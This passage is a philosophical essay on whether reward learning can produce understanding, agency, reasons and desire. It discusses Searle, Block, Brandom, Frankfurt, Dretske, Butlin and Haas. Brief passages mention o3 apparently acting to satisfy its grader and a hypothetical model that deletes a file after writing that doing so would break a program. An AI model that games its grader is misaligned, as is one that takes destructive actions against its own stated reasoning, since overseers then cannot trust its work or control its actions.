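If reward can produce behaviour that something else governs, then being trained by reward doesn't make an agent pursue only reward. This might seem to support the view that intelligence exists beyond reward, but if either the CoinRun agent or the late version of o3 acted more intelligently, it was probably o3, which stayed closer to reward. The CoinRun agent, whose aim differed from its reward, jumped against a wall while the coin lay behind it. To follow the grader, o3 had to apply something it had learned from documents to a task it hadn't seen in them.

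Habits support the same conclusion, since nobody would call a rat smarter than its hungry neighbor for continuing to press a lever after it is full. An aim can differ from reward just because the training was too narrow or circumstances have changed. A person who refuses the experience machine is in a different position if they can say what they would lose by accepting, and might change their mind after hearing a good objection. The coin experiments didn't test for either ability.

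## Understanding and acting for reasons

Someone who refuses the experience machine because they want real friends is acting for a reason. They can state the reason, defend it and perhaps give it up. A rat that stops pressing a lever for food that made it ill also seems to have a good reason, but it can't state or defend it. Some philosophers think the rat lacks a kind of understanding that no history of reward could supply. Others think understanding and wanting begin with learning from reward.

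The best-known arguments that understanding needs something more are about computer programs, stored answers and trained parrots. They hardly mention reward, so it isn't obvious that they count against reward learning.

### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) discussed a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Most readers will conclude that he didn't eat it, though the story doesn't say so. Schank's program could give the same sort of answer using stored information about restaurants, and some researchers claimed that such a program literally understands the story.

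Searle imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, so he can recognise the symbols only by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese about a story, and the rules tell him which symbols to pass back. His answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know that the story is about a hamburger.

1. A computer running a program only manipulates symbols by their shapes.
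2. A person could follow the same rules without understanding what the symbols mean.

Therefore running a program is not enough, by itself, for understanding.

Supporters of the *systems reply* accept that the man understands no Chinese, but they say he is only one part of a system that does. The system also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the paper he works on. Searle answered by supposing that the man memorises everything and works outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system wouldn't either.

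This doesn't quite follow, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks, just as a family can include a doctor without being one. Something inside the man might understand Chinese even if he sincerely says in English that he doesn't. Searle found this absurd and objected that the only reason to believe it is that the answers are correct, when the question was whether correct answers are enough. He is right that the systems reply needs more support, but his answer assumes that nothing in the man could understand Chinese unless the man himself did.

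In the *robot reply*, the computer has a camera, arms and legs, so that it can see things and act on them. Searle replied that some of the symbols coming into the room could come from the camera, and some of those going out could move the robot's legs. The man inside wouldn't know this and would go on matching shapes. Searle also pointed out that anyone who gives this reply concedes that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols.

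Suppose that people outside Searle's Chinese room send in a number as a reward after each answer, and that the rules include instructions for changing them when the number is low. The man's answers would improve, but he would understand no more Chinese than before. So if Searle's argument is sound, it applies equally to programs that learn from reward, programs that learn by copying examples, and programs that never learn at all.

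Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't count against reward learning in animals. He thought that brains produce understanding through their biology, and he found it natural to say that dogs have mental states. He also said that a machine could obviously think, because people are thinking machines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his target was the view that causal roles define mental states, and especially the theory that minds are information-processing systems.

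### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) argued that the right behaviour is not enough for intelligence. He described an unintelligent machine that can respond sensibly to whatever anyone says to it, as a counterexample to the view that this ability is enough for conversational intelligence.

The machine's programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which at least one side talks sensibly. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its next sentence. When the user replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with these three sentences, and so on. The programmers can give the machine a personality by writing what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say.

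The list would be enormous. If a user could choose from only 1,000 remarks at each turn, there would be 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, possible sequences of ten remarks, and the programmers would need a reply for each. But the list is finite, and Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle.

Block said that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compared the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The man's brilliant moves are no evidence that he is brilliant himself. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

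If the machine's programmers chose the replies people would rate most highly, one could even describe it as maximising reward, but it would still only be looking them up.

Block's argument is aimed at machines that look up other people's answers, not at machines that learn from reward. One objection was that his argument would make every machine's intelligence belong to its programmers. Block replied that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own.

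A list that a machine fills in for itself is a harder case. Suppose a program plays a small game thousands of times, learns from reward which move is best in each position, stores those moves and stops learning. It now plays by looking up moves that no programmer thought of, so Block's objection that the intelligence belongs to the programmers doesn't apply. But Block also thought his machine's information processing lacked the "richness" that intelligence needs, though he admitted he couldn't say much about what this richness was. The program's processing may also lack richness when it looks up moves, even if it didn't while the program was learning.

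Language models can't be looking up stored replies as Block's machine does, because no computer could store 10³⁰ of them and the models respond to sentences nobody has written before. Block's argument doesn't settle whether the process that produces their responses is rich enough to count as intelligent.

### The parrot and the speaker

A trained parrot might say "That's red" in exactly the same situations as a person. In *Panoramas of Mind and Meaning*, Robert Brandom (2016) argues that only the person has the concept of red, because only the person knows what follows from the claim, for example that a red apple is coloured, probably ripe and not wholly green. The person also knows what would be evidence for or against the claim.

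Brandom distinguishes labelling a thing from describing it. Suppose you have to clear out an attic where each box has a red, yellow or green sticker. At first you can tell only that boxes with the same colour sticker have something in common. Then the owner explains that red means throw away, green means keep and yellow means decide later. The stickers now describe the boxes, because you know what follows from each colour.

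For Brandom, this understanding is a practical skill that people use when they give and ask for reasons. Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, says that understanding a remark means knowing what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle them to it and what it rules out. For example, someone who says that a figure is square is committed to saying that it has corners and is no longer entitled to call it circular. Other people can ask them to justify the claim.

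The parrot may have learned its phrase from rewards, but Brandom's objection applies to any reliable response by something that doesn't know what follows from it. *Centrality of Sellars Two Ply Account of Observation* compares observers with thermostats and land mines, which also respond reliably to particular conditions but have no knowledge. Brandom adds that a piece of iron "classifies" its surroundings by rusting in some and not in others, which it does without any reward.

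Nothing in this account obviously prevents reward from teaching the missing skill. If knowing what follows from "red" is a practical skill, a teacher could praise a child for good inferences as well as for naming colours correctly.

A more serious difficulty is that being correct differs from being rewarded. Suppose a teacher gives out sweets for saying that 7 × 8 is 54. The children will reliably say it because of the sweets, but it will still be false. This is a good objection to defining correctness by reward, but a weaker objection to learning from reward, since a misprint in a textbook would have the same effect on children who learned by reading.

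A language model can do some of what the parrot can't. Given the claim that an apple is red, it can list sensible consequences and usually identify conflicting claims. It is less clear whether the model commits itself to anything. A person who contradicts themselves owes other people an explanation and may lose their trust. A model can write an apology, but it may start the next conversation with no record of what it said. Brandom treats it as an open question whether an artificial system can have this kind of understanding.

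### Asking whether a desire is a reason

Harry Frankfurt described another ability that reward learners might lack, the ability to care which of their desires wins. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he compared people addicted to the same drug. One hates his addiction and wants the desire for the drug to lose its hold on him. Another also has conflicting desires but doesn't care which of them wins. Frankfurt called him a *wanton*, and thought that all nonhuman animals and very young children were wantons too.

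Frankfurt allowed that a wanton could be very good at working out how to get what he wants, so a wanton could easily be intelligent by McCarthy's definition. Frankfurt's example is about what makes someone a person with free will. A man who doesn't care which desires move him is a wanton whether he is driven by a hunger he was born with or a craving he learned.

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard argued that people can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. For example, a man who wants to send a cruel email can ask whether his anger justifies it. On her account, other animals can't do this because they don't turn their attention to their own desires. Her argument concerns whether a creature can question its desires, regardless of whether they came from reward.

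Reward might help produce the ability to question a desire. Suppose parents keep asking their daughter whether she had a good reason to hit her brother, and they are pleased when she thinks about it. She may learn to ask herself the same question. Reward would then partly explain why she reflects, but it need not govern what she concludes. She might even decide that her parents are wrong, knowing that they won't be pleased.

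Some philosophers doubt that acting for a reason requires reflection. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder pointed out in *Deliberation and Acting for Reasons* (2012) that deliberating is something people do for reasons. If people always had to deliberate before they could act for a reason, they would have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and so on without end. Ryle had used a similar argument against the idea that thinking must come before every intelligent act. Korsgaard can accept this, because she can require people to be able to question a desire without requiring them to do so every time. But Arpaly and Schroeder's argument makes it easier to believe that a creature without this ability could still act for reasons.

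### How reward could give a state its meaning

The philosopher Fred Dretske believed that thought comes to control behaviour through learning, which he did not regard as mechanical reaction. Butlin illustrates Dretske's theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets.

1. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view.
2. The bird learns to peck when it is in that state.
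3. It learns this partly because the state goes with red pellets.

The third condition matters most. If the same state had occurred when grey stones were present instead of red pellets, pecking would have brought no food and the bird wouldn't have learned to do it. The state now causes pecking because of what it indicated during learning. Dretske therefore concludes that the state represents red pellets, and that being in it amounts to the bird's "thinking" that red pellets are there.

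Dretske wanted to explain how the *meaning* of a state could matter to what it causes. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he used the example of a soprano whose singing shatters a glass. Her words mean something, but the glass would have shattered even if they had meant nothing. In the bird, by contrast, the state came to cause pecking because of what it indicated.

This gives Dretske an answer to Searle, who thought that the symbols in a computer have meaning only for the people who build and use it. The state in the bird has meaning without an interpreter. If the bird pecks at a red bead, it has made a mistake, whether or not anyone is watching. A supporter of the robot reply could say the same about a robot that learned from its own successes and failures. The man inside the robot may not know what a symbol stands for, but that doesn't change what the robot learned to use it for.

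The bird still understands very little by Brandom's standards, because it may not know that anything follows from a pellet being red. Dretske's theory explains, at best, where understanding starts.

Daniel Dennett objected in 1991 that it isn't clear why learning should be necessary. Suppose another bird hatches with the same state already connected to pecking, because its ancestors survived by eating red pellets. The two birds' brains could work in exactly the same way. It seems odd to say that only one of them thinks there is a pellet in front of it.

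One reply is that without the learning requirement, the theory would include far too much. Engineers build thermostats with an internal state that occurs at low temperatures and turns on the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant that Dretske discussed, has flowers that change colour at the height of summer, so it must have some state that varies with the season. Few people would say that thought governs either of them. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying because it shows that we would dislike the result without explaining what learning adds. He suggests that an agent may need some independence from the information that went into its original design. He admits that this suggestion needs more defence and accepts the learning requirement to discuss something else.

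Philosophers have imagined a perfect copy of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp. The copy could order lunch and discuss the news, but it has no history of learning. Butlin accepts that, under this requirement, it would not immediately be an agent. Someone who finds this hard to believe has a reason to side with Dennett.

### Why an image classifier has no goals

Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because nothing artificial can be a product of learning. But Butlin objects that Dretske's theory makes it too easy for machines to count as agents. His example is AlexNet, a program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, it received a picture, assigned a probability to each category, and then used the correct label to adjust itself.

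Training can produce a pattern of activity in AlexNet that correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the network to answer "panda". AlexNet learned to link the pattern to that answer because the pattern correlated with pandas, so it meets all three of Dretske's conditions. Butlin nevertheless thinks AlexNet has no goals, since a heart also performs a function but isn't an agent.

AlexNet's answers have no effect on which picture comes next, so it can't learn to give an answer in order to get into a better position later. A program that learns to play Atari video games from the score can learn to do this, for example by moving left now to earn points a few seconds later. Under Butlin's amended theory, a system is an agent only if it has learned to produce its outputs through a process that is sensitive to how they can help it do better later.

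| System | Has it learned? | Does the process take account of how outputs affect later inputs? | Agent, according to Butlin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Yes | No | No |
| Program that finds which of several slot machines pays best | Yes | No | Not usually |
| Planner that receives a complete model from its programmer | No | Yes | No |
| Model trained only to predict text | Yes | No | No |
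| Program trained by reward to play video games | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On Butlin's account, a program that learns from reward by playing slot machines usually isn't an agent, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. Reward learning gives a system goals only when its actions affect the situations it faces later.

Butlin says he is not describing what it is to have a goal in mind, or what separates goal-directed action from habit. A rat that is full but still presses a lever out of habit is an agent in his sense, because it learned to press for the sake of later food. His theory explains how reward can give a whole system something to succeed or fail at, but having that requires much less than understanding why it acts.

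Butlin argues that a model trained only to predict text isn't an agent, even when it writes a long answer. Each word it writes becomes part of its next input, but it never learned to make use of this. When developers instead reward a language model for the result of a long task, each step it takes affects what it sees afterwards, and the reward depends on the whole sequence. By Butlin's test, such a model would probably be an agent.

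### Looking ahead as a way of having reasons

Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that artificial reward learners that search ahead through a model of their environment can do something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons".

The model-based learner that switched from the lever to the chain shows why this is plausible. The lever's food had become worthless, which is a genuine reason not to press it, and the learner switched because it represented that fact. If the food regained its value, the same process would lead the learner back to the lever.

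Korsgaard would probably say that this learner does only part of what acting for a reason involves. It can work out what the lever leads to, but it can't question whether food should matter to it, because its reward function has already determined that. The learner resembles a wanton who plans well. Butlin's claim seems right if acting for a reason only means acting on facts that favour the action, given what one wants. But if it means being able to question what one wants, searching ahead isn't enough.

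A more recent paper, *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), proposes that an agent is something that can model what would happen if it acted in different ways. It allows for both natural and artificial agents. This account appears to exclude a program that plays video games using only stored values, which Butlin counts as an agent. But it might include a system that had never received a reward, if someone had given it a good enough model of what its actions do.

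Language models complicate the account because they can write about possible actions without that writing controlling what they do. A model may write that deleting a file would break a program and then delete the file. The experiment with o3 suggests that a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards can affect its actions, but it doesn't show that the model could question whether the grader's approval was worth having.

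In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Chandra Sripada asks whether an agent with a reinforcement learning architecture could be morally responsible, meaning that it would be appropriate to praise, blame or punish it. Punishment in this sense is more than a negative reward, because people who blame someone usually also want that person to understand why the action was wrong. A program could respond perfectly to negative rewards without being able to understand why its action was wrong.

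### Valuation and the reward theory of desire

The philosopher John Haugeland said the trouble with classical computers is that they "don't give a damn". In *The Evaluative Mind*, Julia Haas (2023) thinks reinforcement learning shows how a mind could care about things. On her view, minds represent what things are like and also constantly assess them as better or worse. She calls this assessment *valuation* and argues that it guides what people see, attend to, remember and choose.

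Haas's most striking example comes from experiments that show a different picture to each eye. People alternate between seeing one picture and the other, rather than seeing a mixture. They tend to see a picture first or for longer if the experimenter has linked it with reward, and to see the other one if the experimenter has linked it with punishment. Haas argues that how informative the pictures are can't alone explain which one people see, because a picture linked with punishment is informative too.

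Haas also discusses remembering to do something later, such as posting a letter. People do this better when they expect to be paid. Parkinson's disease damages the brain's reward system, so she predicts that people with the disease will be worse at it, and many studies have found that they are. The Parkinson's evidence is weaker, because the disease also affects mood and planning, and either could impair this kind of memory.

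Haas claims only that valuation is widespread. She rejects the claim that it guides everything the mind does, because one counterexample would refute that claim and because evolution has probably left people with some abilities that don't depend on valuation. She considers, but doesn't accept, the idea that valuation comes before perception and thought. Her caution seems justified, because the fact that reward affects which of two pictures a person sees doesn't show that reward gave them the ability to recognise what is in the pictures.

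Valuation also happens without the person deciding anything. It could explain why some things matter to a creature, but not how a person asks whether those things should matter.

Schroeder used the brain's reward system to explain desire in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and he and Arpaly developed the idea in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). According to their reward theory, to want something for its own sake is to represent it in a way that makes it count as a reward for one's learning system. Suppose Ana wants her brother to recover from an illness. On this theory, her desire is her brain's treatment of his recovery as a reward. Her hope, her pleasure at good news and her trips to the hospital are typical effects of the desire.

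On this theory, Ana still wants her brother to be well, rather than a signal in her brain, and she need not be selfish. She could refuse a machine that only made her believe he was well. The theory also explains desires that nobody can act on, such as a fan's desire for his team to have won yesterday's match.

One objection is that the theory gets the explanation backwards, since the good news seems rewarding *because* Ana wants her brother to recover. The theory's defenders can reply that the desire and the brain's treating his recovery as a reward are the same thing, just as water and H₂O are, so neither explains the other.

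The reward theory of desire is harder to defend against an example in which learning from reward is missing. Most people would say that a creature wants food if it looks for food, enjoys eating and is upset when it finds none, even if its brain has never had a signal that strengthens behaviour. The theory may therefore be right about desire in humans and other mammals without being right about desire in every possible creature.

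Evidence about dopamine raises another doubt. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argued in 1998 that dopamine mainly makes things attractive to pursue, rather than teaching animals what is good. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine still react to sugar as though they like it, but they won't go and get food. If Berridge and Robinson are right, the system that Schroeder identified with reward may have more to do with motivation, which would support the older theory that wanting something means being disposed to pursue it.

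If a language model trained with rewards stops learning and receives no reward signal once people are using it, the reward theory oddly implies that it no longer wants anything, even if it keeps working towards the same results. On Butlin's account, it would still be an agent because of how it learned.
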